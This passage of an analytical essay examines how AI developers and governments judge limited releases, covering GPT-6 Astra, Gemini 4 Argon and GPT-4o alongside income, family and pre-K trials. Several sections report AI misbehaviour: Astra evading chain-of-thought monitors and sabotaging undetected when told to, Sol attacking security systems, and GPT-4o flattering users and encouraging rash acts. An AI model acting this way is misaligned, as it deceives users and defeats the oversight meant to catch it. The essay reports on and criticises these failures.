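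The company then reported how well the safeguards worked. In tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also gave both models very difficult tasks with tempting targets nearby, to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. Sol did so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

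These measures are useful and have a clear comparator, but OpenAI's post gives no threshold for an unacceptable result. The comparison with Sol cannot supply one. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the jailbreak requests, about a fifth of Sol's 41%, but if each failure could do five times as much damage, the expected harm per attempt would be roughly the same. OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers and monitoring, so the true risk depends on how often an attacker gets past all of them. The zero in the other test also needs a margin of error. At 95% confidence, no attempts in 100 independent tests would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and no attempts in 1,000 with up to about 0.3%.

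OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release on 3 September, reported that monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks. But Astra was also harder to monitor. It had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read for signs of trouble, and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected.

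A non-inferiority margin would have helped OpenAI decide whether this was tolerable. OpenAI said it went ahead because the evasion mostly appeared when testers had asked for it and because Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. These are good reasons, but readers cannot tell how much more monitoring the company would have been willing to lose.

The order of access was also more complicated than a steady widening from one group to the next. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI would initially limit Astra to businesses, but OpenAI called Astra the most capable model it had "ever broadly deployed". OpenAI clearly did restrict advanced cybersecurity work, which it opened first to a small group of alpha testers and planned to open later to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It did not tie that expansion to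 any result from the alpha testers.

Access can also widen without new users, because relaxing a safeguard lets existing users do more with the model. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt more legitimate work at launch than it ultimately wanted, and planned to keep adjusting them. A success criterion for Astra would have to cover these adjustments as well as admission to Daybreak Blue.

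### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September but withheld it from the public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The first users were trusted cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program. They and Google's own teams were to get a version without cyber guardrails (Zorz, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, 2026). Paid API customers and Google AI Ultra subscribers would come next.

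According to Zorz, Google said it was meanwhile adjusting the guardrails with feedback from early testers, strengthening safeguards against cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and taking part in a voluntary US government process for access before release. Kanchwala (2026), in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, reported no date for the general release, only a promise of wider access "as soon as possible". Neither journalist reported a result that would trigger or prevent the general release. The work on safeguards resembles a readiness criterion, but an outsider could not have told when it was complete.

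Thirteen days after the announcement, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) introduced the model to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers. Oberoi's *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (2026) reported that subscribers to Google's Pro and Ultra plans were getting it through the Gemini app and Google Search. On the same day, Google published an account of its safety work, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026).

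Thirteen days may be long enough to find guardrails that block harmless requests, because affected testers can report them immediately, but it is a short time for learning whether people misuse a model. Users of the version without cyber guardrails could not test how well those guardrails worked.

Google also had reasons to hurry. Kanchwala points out that it had not released a new flagship model since November 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic had moved ahead. Google announced which customers would get Argon next, and at what price, before the first group could have produced much evidence. A bad result would have been awkward for Google, as it would be for Campbell's trapped administrators.

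### The parts each company stated

The table compares what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stated about moving from restricted to wider access. It draws on Anthropic's description of Project Glasswing, OpenAI's two posts about Astra, and press reports of Google's announcement on 30 September.

| Part | Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome measure | None for widening | Refusals, rule-breaking and ease of monitoring, but not tied to wider cyber access | Feedback from early testers, with no specific measure |
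| Population | Launch partners and over 40 other organisations | Alpha testers for advanced cyber work | Trusted cyber defenders |
| Comparator | None | GPT-5.6 Sol | None reported for safety |
| Threshold | None | One for stronger safeguards, none for wider access | None reported |
| Time horizon | None | None | "As soon as possible" |
| Uncertainty | No rule | Caveats about some tests, but no rule | No rule reported |
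| Decision | None specified | Open advanced cyber work to more defenders | Admit API customers and Ultra subscribers |
| Who decides | Not stated | OpenAI | Not reported |

The companies were most specific about who would get access first, which they had to decide before starting. OpenAI published far more evidence about Astra than it had about GPT-2 in 2019. But it made its main safety judgement before the alpha testers began, so it stated no test that the limited release of the cyber capabilities had to pass.

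### Why developers rely on judgement

Anthropic argues that AI is developing too quickly for a company to give "highly specific advance detail" about the evaluations that will show whether a model has crossed a threshold. It prefers to require a strong argument for safety and leave developers free to choose the evidence. The company acknowledges that developers may then disagree about what counts as a good argument. It would ultimately like third parties to judge whether the arguments are adequate.

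Anthropic's own experience supports part of this case. In February 2026, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage so that it would not rely on those assessments alone. Fixed rules had also caused minor problems. The company once finished a round of evaluations three days after its own deadline because staff were improving the tests, and it later lengthened the interval between evaluations to avoid rushed work.

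Google likewise expects "some level of subjective analysis" while the science of risk assessment is immature, and says it cannot always predict which safeguards future models will need. The Frontier Model Forum finds cyber thresholds difficult to set and to evaluate. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench illustrates this. If OpenAI had fixed a pass mark on that test a year earlier, its results might have measured how much the model remembered. OpenAI's staff needed the freedom to notice the problem and build a better test.

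Competition is another reason. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research. This is an argument against promising to stop regardless of what rivals do, but a developer could still publish a criterion and admit when a model has missed it. Anthropic already does something similar with its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets nonbinding goals that the company grades publicly.

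The argument from uncertainty is strongest for models that do not exist yet. By the time a limited release begins, the developer has the model, has tested the safeguards and knows who the first users are, so it only has to plan a few weeks or months ahead. On 1 September, OpenAI could have named the rate of successful jailbreaks, or the kind of incident among the alpha testers, that would keep Daybreak Blue from expanding, even though it could not have specified the right tests for a 2028 model.

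## Choosing which outcomes count

If OpenAI had made a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks its test for expanding Daybreak Blue, it would have judged the expansion by what attackers might gain. It could instead have counted the flaws that defenders repaired, or the legitimate requests that the safeguards blocked. Even if OpenAI measured all three well, they could support different decisions. To choose among them, OpenAI would have to decide whose gains and losses matter most, and it could not settle that with better statistics.

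A programme's sponsors usually seek some benefits and want to limit some harms. The programme may also affect people who never use it, such as the children of someone who receives a benefit or the neighbours of a family that gets help. Sponsors overlook these effects most easily, because non-users don't fill in the surveys or press the feedback buttons.

### Hours of work and broken marriages

A negative income tax guarantees a family a minimum income and reduces the payment as the family earns more. One plan in the American experiments guaranteed $3,800 a year to a family of four and reduced the payment by 50 cents for each dollar earned. A family earning $2,000 received $2,800 in payments, and payments stopped at earnings of $7,600. Supporters hoped to reduce poverty, but politicians worried that people would stop working.

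The federal government tested the idea in four experiments. According to GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, they ran from 1968 to 1978 in New Jersey; rural North Carolina and Iowa; Gary, Indiana; and Seattle and Denver. Researchers grouped families by income and other characteristics, then randomly assigned families within each group to a payment plan or a control group. They designed the experiments to measure hours of work and earnings. The main outcome was therefore a drawback of the policy, and the best result its supporters could hope for was a small drop in work and earnings.

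That is roughly what they got. The most widely cited estimates for Seattle and Denver are that husbands worked about 7% fewer hours and wives about 14% fewer. According to *A Retrospective on the Negative Income Tax Experiments*, the researchers were pleased with how small the reductions were, while many newspapers treated any reduction as severely damaging to the idea. In a 1986 conference paper, *The Income Maintenance Experiments and the Issues of Marital Stability*, the economist Glen Cain judged the reductions neither large enough nor small enough for a definitive verdict. An agreed limit on lost work would have made a verdict possible.

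Even these figures are now disputed. Riddell and Riddell (2025), in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?*, restored many families whom earlier researchers had dropped and added paper records from a similar Canadian experiment in Manitoba. They estimate that wives' working hours fell by 21% in Denver and 36% in New Jersey. Comparing these percentages is misleading because few wives in New Jersey already had jobs. In hours, the fall was smaller there, at 86 a year against 101 in Denver.

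The finding about marriage did the most political damage. The existing welfare programme, Aid to Families with Dependent Children, mostly paid single mothers, and critics said it gave fathers a reason to leave. A negative income tax would also pay couples who stayed together, so its supporters expected it to keep families intact. But in 1977 three sociologists, Lyle Groeneveld, Michael Hannan and Nancy Tuma, reported that during the first two years in Seattle and Denver, almost twice as many couples had broken up in the experimental group as in the control group.

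Their final report in 1983 put the increase at 40% to 60% for white and black couples. These figures came from the first three years of the five-year plans, when white couples broke up at 1.53 times the control group's rate and black couples at 1.57 times. In the three-year plans, the ratios were 1.10 and 1.16. Hispanic couples showed almost no effect under plans of either length. The experiment's director, Robert Spiegelman, acknowledged that "the experimental design only considered the labor supply response" and that his team had paid serious attention to family breakup only after seeing the first findings.

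By then the Carter administration had proposed cash assistance for poor two-parent families, and opponents used the findings against it. At Senate hearings in November 1978, a Labor Department official described the effects as marginal. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan asked whether a 60% increase was marginal. He thought "the world would go on" if white men worked 3.2 fewer hours a week, but "breaking up families is a large event" (Cain and Wissoker 1988, *Marital Breakups in the Seattle-Denver Income Maintenance Experiment*). He was weighing one outcome against the other, a judgment he could not get from the researchers' data.

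### The dispute over the marriage finding

Cain and Douglas Wissoker reanalysed the data and reached a different conclusion, which they set out in *Do income maintenance programs break up marriages?* (1988) and published in a sociology journal in 1990. The original researchers had combined families who received payments alone with families who were also offered training and job counselling. Among couples with children, 870 had been assigned to both, 473 to payments alone and 547 to the control group. Cain and Wissoker separated the two treatment groups and used all the years of data instead of the first three.

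Cain and Wissoker found that couples on payments alone broke up about 14% more often than the control group, a difference that chance could explain. In a typical year, about 57 of every 1,000 such couples would separate, compared with 50 in the control group. They then allowed for couples who had dropped out of the experiment, who made up 20% of the control group but 12% of those receiving payments. A wife who separated had good reason to stay in the experiment if her payments would rise, whereas a separating couple in the control group had little reason to keep answering questions. Allowing for the dropouts cut the difference to about 5%, but this result depended on assumptions about how many of the missing couples had separated.

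Cain and Wissoker also argued that temporary payments could bring a divorce forward without causing it, because a wife who intended to leave would do better to go before the payments ended. When they allowed the effect to change over time, early breakups among families receiving payments were largely offset by fewer breakups later.

Tuma had already answered an earlier version of these arguments in a published reply to Cain. She pointed out that a statistically insignificant result meant little, because the experiment could reliably detect only increases in breakups of roughly 40% or more. Cain himself estimated that payments alone increased breakups by 17% for white couples and 31% for black couples. She objected to his leaving out childless couples, and defended her team's emphasis on the five-year plans by comparing them to a stronger dose of a drug. When her team pooled the data with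 New Jersey's, they found a statistically significant increase in breakups of 25% to 35%. She conceded that neither side's estimates were precise enough for planning policy.

David Ellwood, who also commented on Cain's paper, thought the data were too limited for firm conclusions. Of the 263 couples in the Seattle control group, 53 dropped out, more than the 31 known to have separated. Some effects changed direction when researchers divided the families by city and ethnic group.

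Riddell and Riddell have since found that the increase comes entirely from Seattle, where random assignment appears to have failed. The treatment and control families there differed before the payments began. Payments were associated with a rise in breakups of seven percentage points in Seattle, but only 1.5 points in Denver, which could easily be chance, and almost none in Manitoba. The payments therefore probably did not break up many marriages, though a small effect remains possible.

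The dispute was about values as well as statistics. Cain noted that a couple who separate because they can now afford to may be better off. He also described how divorces could rise while children's lives became more stable. If payments encouraged unmarried parents to marry and some of them later divorced, their children would still have lived with both parents for longer than if the parents had never married. Someone worried about public spending might reasonably count breakups, because separate households cost more to support, but for a person concerned with children, it would be better to measure how the children were doing.

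### How England "turned around" its troubled families

In 2011 David Cameron's government promised to turn around the lives of 120,000 troubled families in England by 2015. The families had several problems at once, such as crime, truancy and unemployment. The Department for Communities and Local Government offered councils up to £4,000 per family, and part of the money depended on results.

The department's definition of "turned around" gave councils two ways to qualify for a payment. A family could reduce its antisocial behaviour and youth crime by set percentages and get its children attending school, or an adult could move from benefits into steady work. A family could count as turned around even if it still had problems with debt, illness or violence at home. By May 2015 councils had reported success with 116,654 of about 117,900 families, or roughly 99%.

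The figure was not checked against a comparison group. Councils selected families when things were going badly, and some would have improved anyway. Judith Gueron (2016) makes the same point in *The Politics and Practice of Social Experiments* about welfare-to-work schemes, where some people find jobs without help.

The independent evaluation, which the research firm Ecorys led and published in October 2016, tried to allow for this by comparing families on the programme with similar families outside it. It found no consistent evidence of a significant effect on the main outcomes, including employment, benefit claims, school attendance and offending. Families on the programme were, however, more optimistic about their future and more likely to say they were coping financially. The lack of a consistent measured effect and the 99% figure could both be accurate, because a family can meet the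 payment criteria without the programme having caused the improvement.

The department replied that gaps in councils' data had prevented the evaluators from establishing whether the programme worked, and maintained that it had improved the lives of thousands of families. The first point is fair, since a study with poor data can miss a real effect, but the lack of evidence also undermines the claim of 99% success. In December 2016 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee called the phrase "turned around" misleading because it implied lasting change when the department had measured short-term results.

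The programme's second phase, which began in 2015, used a wider set of problems and required "significant and sustained progress". An official evaluation in 2019 found that 1.7% of children in the programme were in care about two years after joining, compared with 2.5% in a matched group. The first phase's payment test had not included children in care. The later result suggests that the department had originally overlooked an important outcome, though it does not show that the first phase worked.

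### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update's results looked good in two kinds of test. The company first ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions without involving users. It then ran A/B tests, which gave the update to a small share of users and compared how people responded to the two versions. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back over these comments, but released it because the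 users in the A/B tests seemed to like it.

The measures in the A/B tests included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage patterns. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal for the update, so it was partly judging the model on how well it won approval, which it had been trained to do. People often enjoy flattery, so a more flattering model could score higher while giving worse advice. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

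Staff monitoring early use over the weekend saw that something was wrong. Late on Sunday 27 April they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's published guidelines for its models discouraged it, but no test before release measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, so they could miss cases where ChatGPT encouraged a rash decision by a user who meant no harm.

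OpenAI said it would change its launch process in several ways:

- Problems with hallucination (making things up), deception, reliability and personality can now block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the review before release.
- Some updates will go first to volunteers who want to give detailed feedback.
- Hands-on testing will carry more weight, and the company will improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.
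- OpenAI will announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The first change is the most important because OpenAI can no longer excuse a model's bad behaviour on the grounds that users like it. But OpenAI did not say how much sycophancy would be too much, so a future team could still disagree about whether an update should pass.

### One main benefit

Sponsors who want to claim that a programme works should name one primary outcome, the measure on which the claim depends. If they test twenty independent measures and the programme has no effect, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level.

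Requiring success on every measure can lead sponsors to reject a programme that works. Suppose a programme improves five outcomes, and the pilot has an 80% chance of detecting each improvement. If the five results are independent, the pilot will detect all of them only about a third of the time. Sponsors can still report several outcomes, but they should say which one determines success and use the others to help interpret the result.

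A combined score avoids both problems but hides a decision about weights. A developer that adds user satisfaction to accuracy has to decide how many satisfied users make up for one wrong answer. That tradeoff may be right, but the developer should state the weights it chose.

The negative income tax experiments had a clear primary outcome, hours of work, which answered the question politicians were asking about cost. It did not measure how much better off the families felt. In Manitoba, researchers asked husbands and wives about their happiness and their marriages, then left the answers on paper for decades. When Riddell and Riddell analysed them, they found that marital satisfaction was about 17% higher among women offered the payments than in the control group, and about 8% higher among men. If legislators had seen such a result in 1978, they would at least have had a benefit to weigh against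 the lost hours of work.

### Harms that no benefit may offset

Moynihan was willing to trade some hours of work for less poverty, but he gave family breakup far more weight. A developer can turn this kind of judgement into a harm limit, a level of harm that blocks expansion however good the other results are. For GPT-4o, OpenAI might have set a limit on how often the model could encourage a user in crisis to act rashly. Exceeding that limit would have blocked expansion even if other users praised the model.

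Such limits suit harms that are severe or hard to reverse, and harms to people who get none of the benefit. Users can decide whether a model's help is worth putting up with a tone they dislike, but if the model encourages a user to quit a job, the user's spouse is affected without having made any such choice. To find such harms, the developer would need to look beyond user ratings to incident reports, complaints or follow-up interviews.

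Every useful product causes some harm, so enough absolute limits could block every product. That is a good reason to keep the list short and to weigh ordinary inconveniences against benefits as usual. A harm limit can be above zero, but extra benefits cannot justify exceeding it.

The limit also has to apply to the harm that people object to. A limit on marital breakups would have counted a woman's escape from a violent husband as a failure. A limit also gives little protection if the trial is too small to detect a breach. On Tuma's figures, a rule allowing at most a 20% rise in breakups would have been almost useless in Seattle and Denver, because a 30% rise could have been reported as no significant change.

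### Outcomes that nobody planned to judge

No list of outcomes will be complete, so the criteria must also cover unforeseen outcomes. One rule is that an unforeseen outcome may stop an expansion but may not justify one by itself. A sponsor who searches the results for benefits will usually find some, so an unexpected benefit should be tested as the primary outcome of a new trial before it is used to justify expansion. An unexpected harm deserves a quicker response, because expansion could expose many more people to it before anyone has confirmed it.

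The marriage finding is a hard test of this rule. It came from a large randomised experiment, and in 1978 nobody had yet shown that random assignment had failed in Seattle. Legislators would have been careless to ignore an apparent 60% rise in family breakup. Under the rule, they could have halted the plan because of a result that now looks mostly wrong, and poor couples would have gone without support.

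The rule should therefore also pause an expansion for a fixed period after a surprising harm, while independent researchers check the result and measure the harm deliberately. In 1978, such researchers could have compared Seattle with Denver and followed up the couples who had dropped out. They could also have investigated why, among white couples on five-year plans, the least generous payments appeared to raise breakups by 82% and the most generous by only 14%, even though the least generous plans paid a separated wife no more than existing welfare did.

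The original researchers, Groeneveld, Tuma and Hannan, suggested as an explanation in *The Effects of Negative Income Tax Programs on Marital Dissolution* (1980) that the experimental payments differed from welfare in more than the amount of money. Tuma later argued that the payments were easier to claim, less embarrassing and better explained to families. If so, officials could have changed those features and tested the programme again before giving up on it. Instead, the finding became conventional wisdom. The Senate Finance Committee's *Materials Related to Welfare Research and Experimentation* (1978) had noted that people did not always accept the conclusions drawn from the experiments, but Cain's challenge to the marriage result came eight years after the hearings.

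If researchers have not confirmed the harm by the end of the pause, the decision to expand should rest on the original criteria. Otherwise, opponents could keep a programme on hold indefinitely by searching for bad results, just as supporters search for good ones. The same rule would apply to unexpected benefits. The marital satisfaction results from Manitoba justify measuring satisfaction in the next income experiment, but not skipping that experiment and starting a national programme.

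The evidence needed to justify a pause should depend on how much harm the delay would do. OpenAI could have paused in April 2025 because of its testers' vague unease, since users would only have had to keep the existing GPT-4o for a few more days or weeks while staff tested for sycophancy. A government that delays a payment to poor families needs stronger evidence and should keep the delay short.

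## Early measures used in place of later outcomes

When a model's effects are slow to appear, a developer has to judge a limited release by a proxy measure, as OpenAI did when it relied on users' ratings of GPT-4o. For example, Google released Gemini 4 Argon to consumers thirteen days after announcing it. That was far too short a time to show whether doctors who consult such a model every day lose some of their skill, or whether children who do their homework with it know more a year later.

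### When a proxy can stand in for the outcome

An early measure that correlates with a later outcome may still be a poor proxy, because improving the measure may not improve the outcome. Five-year-olds who know their letters tend to read well at eleven, but some of them know their letters because their parents read to them every night, which would have helped them at eleven anyway. A preschool that teaches other children the alphabet does not give them that nightly reading, so they may not become better readers. Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022) raise a similar doubt about self-control in *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior*. Children who develop more self-control grow into healthier and better-off adults, but it is an open question whether a programme that instils it would have the same result.

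A programme can affect the later outcome through the proxy or by some other route. In the simplest case its total effect is a sum:

effect on outcome = (effect on proxy × effect of each unit of that change on the outcome) + effect by other routes

Suppose a preschool raises children's letter scores by ten points, and each of those points adds 0.2 points to their reading scores at eleven. Suppose also that long days in a crowded class make the children more disruptive, which costs them three points of reading. The early test shows a gain of ten points, and the children end up one point behind. (These figures are invented.) For the proxy to be a valid stand-in, four things have to be true:

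1. The programme changes what the proxy is meant to measure, and does not merely raise the score.
2. The change that the programme causes goes on to affect the outcome, by a roughly known amount.
3. The programme has no large effect on the outcome by other routes.
4. These relationships still hold for the people, and the version of the programme, that the expansion will involve.

A correlation between a proxy and a later outcome does not show that a programme that improves the proxy will also improve the outcome. The best evidence comes from earlier trials that measured both. If the trials with larger early gains on the proxy also had larger gains in the outcome years later, the proxy has some record of predicting a programme's later effect. This comparison requires several trials, because each one supplies only one pair of results.

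### Tennessee's four-year-olds

Since 2005, Tennessee has offered four-year-olds from low-income families across the state a year of free pre-kindergarten, for at least five and a half hours a day. In 2009 and 2010, researchers at Vanderbilt University worked with 79 sites that had more applicants than places. They put the applicants in random order, which determined who received an offer and who stayed on the waiting list. Campbell had proposed this kind of lottery forty years earlier. The main sample had 2,990 children, of whom 1,852 received an offer.

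The first results were good. *A Randomized Control Trial of a Statewide Voluntary Prekindergarten Program* (Lipsey, Farran and Hofer, 2015) reports on 1,076 of the children, whom the team tested individually. At the end of the year, the pre-K children scored higher on all six tests of literacy, language and mathematics. Their combined score was 0.32 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how widely the children's scores vary), which is typical for pre-K programmes. Their kindergarten teachers also thought they were better prepared and got on better with other children.

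Most of the gain had disappeared by the end of kindergarten. By third grade, the children offered a place scored below the waiting-list group on the state's tests, with clear gaps in mathematics and science. In sixth grade, when most were about twelve, they were behind by 0.13 standard deviations in English, 0.18 in mathematics and 0.13 in science. These figures understate the effect of attending pre-K. Some families turned the offer down and 389 of the 1,138 children in the waiting-list group got a place anyway, so the offer changed attendance for only about 53% of the children. Durkin and colleagues therefore estimate that attending lowered scores by nearly twice as much, including by a third of a standard deviation in mathematics.

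About 23% of the children with an offer had broken school rules at least once by sixth grade, compared with 18.5% of the control group. More of them were also in special education, although this may partly reflect the extra year schools had to identify them. The difference in special education shrank when the researchers allowed for missing records, but the differences in test scores remained.

Durkin and colleagues suggest that pre-K mainly taught skills that can be fully mastered, such as the 26 letters of the alphabet, which the other children learned in kindergarten. This can explain why the early advantage vanished but not why the pre-K children then fell behind, so pre-K must also have affected them in some other way. The researchers speculate that adults have to impose so much control on a class of 20 four-year-olds that the children develop less self-control.

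Later schooling may matter too. Among the 12% of children who went on to better schools and teachers, pre-K had a positive effect on third-grade scores. If later schooling decides whether the gains last, the early test may have measured a real benefit that most Tennessee schools did not sustain, but it was still a poor guide to the programme's later results in those schools. Children who attend now may fare differently, because the programme has since changed. Chalkbeat's *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers* reports that the team's first findings contributed to a 2016 state law designed to raise the quality of pre-K.

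Sixth-grade scores are themselves a proxy for how the children will fare as adults. MIT economists found that pre-K in Boston did not change test scores but made students 6% more likely to graduate from high school and about 8% more likely to go straight to college (Fortune, 2022). The Tennessee team also followed its children through high school, but Vanderbilt University's project site still has no results on how pre-K affected them at that age.

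### Moving to Opportunity

Between 1994 and 1998, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development recruited 4,604 families for an experiment called Moving to Opportunity. The families lived in public housing in poor parts of Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York, and the department randomly assigned them to three groups. Families in the first group received help finding a home and a rent voucher that they could at first use only in areas where fewer than 10% of people were poor. The second group received an ordinary voucher, and the control group received no voucher.

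Earlier evaluations found that the move improved adults' health and made families safer. They found no detectable effect on the earnings of adults or older teenagers, which suggested that neighbourhoods mattered little for economic success. They could not yet measure the effect on the younger children's adult earnings, because those children were not old enough to have careers.

Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, later linked the families to federal tax records. Adults still showed no gain. But in their mid-twenties, children whose families had received the restricted voucher before the children turned 13 had incomes that were, on average, $1,624 a year higher than the control group's. Only 48% of these children's families had used the voucher, and for the children who moved, the estimated gain was $3,477, or 31%. For those aged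 13 to 18 at the start, the estimate was slightly negative, perhaps because moving cut them off from their friends.

Chetty and his colleagues had predicted this pattern from a separate study of more than five million families, and it held up in tests that adjusted for the number of subgroups. Both facts reduce the risk that the gain was a chance result of searching through subgroups. They also showed how the effect had been missed. When they used only data up to 2008 and did not divide the children by age, they found no effect on the children's economic outcomes.

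Officials who judged Tennessee's programme at kindergarten entry would have expanded it, even though the children who attended were behind in sixth grade. They would also have ended the vouchers if they had judged them by the parents' earnings, because the benefit went to the parents' younger children and appeared later. A higher standard of proof, such as a larger required early gain, might have prevented the first mistake but would have made the second even more likely.

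### Written tests and laboratory work

AI developers fear that their models could help beginners make biological weapons, and written tests have been a common way to measure that risk. On a test of practical problems in virology, a leading model outscored 94% of the experts it was compared with. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) then gave 57 novices difficult written and computer-based problems, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. Those with the models were about four times as accurate, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison.

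If these scores were a valid proxy for laboratory skill, beginners with a model should also do much better in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half were randomly assigned to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the rest could use only ordinary internet sources. The tasks modelled parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

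The models sometimes gave wrong answers that a novice could not recognise as wrong. Some of the work also depends on seeing and handling things, and participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to test this.

The trial's results are compatible with a modest benefit from the models. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of those without AI. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. That is well short of what the fourfold advantage on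 written problems had suggested.

When a proxy measures a dangerous ability, overstating the risk is safer than understating it. If a company adds safeguards because of a high written score and the danger turns out to be small, some legitimate researchers lose help they could have used. Treating the laboratory result as evidence of safety could be a worse mistake, since a determined attacker may have more skill and more time than the trial's volunteers. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The result also soon became dated, because GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial and GPT-6 Astra followed about a year after it ended.

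### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often have no senior colleague to ask. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which uses an OpenAI model to check the officers' notes as they type and warns them about possible mistakes. OpenAI partnered with Penda to study the tool, hoping to narrow the gap between what models can do and how people use them, which OpenAI calls the "model-implementation gap".

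*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent doctors judged that clinicians with the AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' reports of their own outcomes did not clearly differ between the two groups.

A randomised trial followed, with patients' health as the main outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and analysed 9,347 of their patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated failure rate was lower with the tool, but the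 plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so chance could explain the difference.

The early measures had improved again. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes when the clinician had used AI Consult. Yet the researchers found no improvement in the use of antibiotics for fever, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. One possible reason is that AI Consult improved the notes more than the care, since it checks the notes and the experts judged care by them.

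Another possibility is that care did improve but the trial ended too soon to show it. Most patients recover from a minor infection whatever the clinician does, while untreated high blood pressure causes damage over years. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who referred an infant with a heart murmur to a specialist after AI Consult checked her work. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. The specialist confirmed a heart defect, and the child may need surgery. One case is not evidence of an average effect, but a trial that stops after 14 days would capture little of the benefit of such a referral. Agweyu and colleagues also raise the possibility that clinicians who rely on the tool for years could lose skill, which so short a trial would not detect either.

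Deaths and hospital admissions would have been better measures, but they were so rare that detecting a modest difference would have taken more than 100,000 patients. The researchers and their partners decided not to extend the trial. Penda's case for keeping the tool now rests on better notes, no sign of harm and a small saving. Antibiotics cost about 15 cents less per patient in the AI group, and the model cost four cents. These reasons may well be enough to justify a cheap tool that clinicians can ignore, but they would be weak evidence that the tool makes patients healthier.

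### Acting before the outcome is known

A developer that cannot wait for the true outcome can widen access provisionally, based on the proxy. It sets a date by which the later outcome should be known and states the result required by then. The wider access ends on that date unless the evidence supports renewing it. The date must allow enough time for the effect to appear. Tennessee's programme, for example, would have passed a review held at the start of kindergarten, before the later outcomes were known.

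Provisional expansion exposes more people to any harm that the proxy missed. It also becomes harder to reverse as customers build the model into their work, which gives the developer a growing incentive to interpret the evidence favorably. When developers replace models within months, a model may be gone before its review, and the permission then passes to a successor that nobody has tested for the long-term effect. The developer could prevent this by attaching the review date to a use, such as advice to clinicians, so that every later model in that use inherits it. But evidence about an old model may then restrict a new one, perhaps unfairly.

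The developer can keep following its first users whether or not it expands the deployment. Existing records make this much easier. Tennessee's school database still covered 90% of the children in sixth grade, whereas only about a quarter of parents in the first year had returned consent for individual testing. Chetty and his colleagues could measure incomes long after the vouchers were issued because the tax authorities had recorded them anyway. A developer's own logs record what people asked a model but seldom what happened to them next, so it would need links to hospital, school or employer records. It should ask users for permission at the start, before they stop using the model, though some will reasonably refuse.

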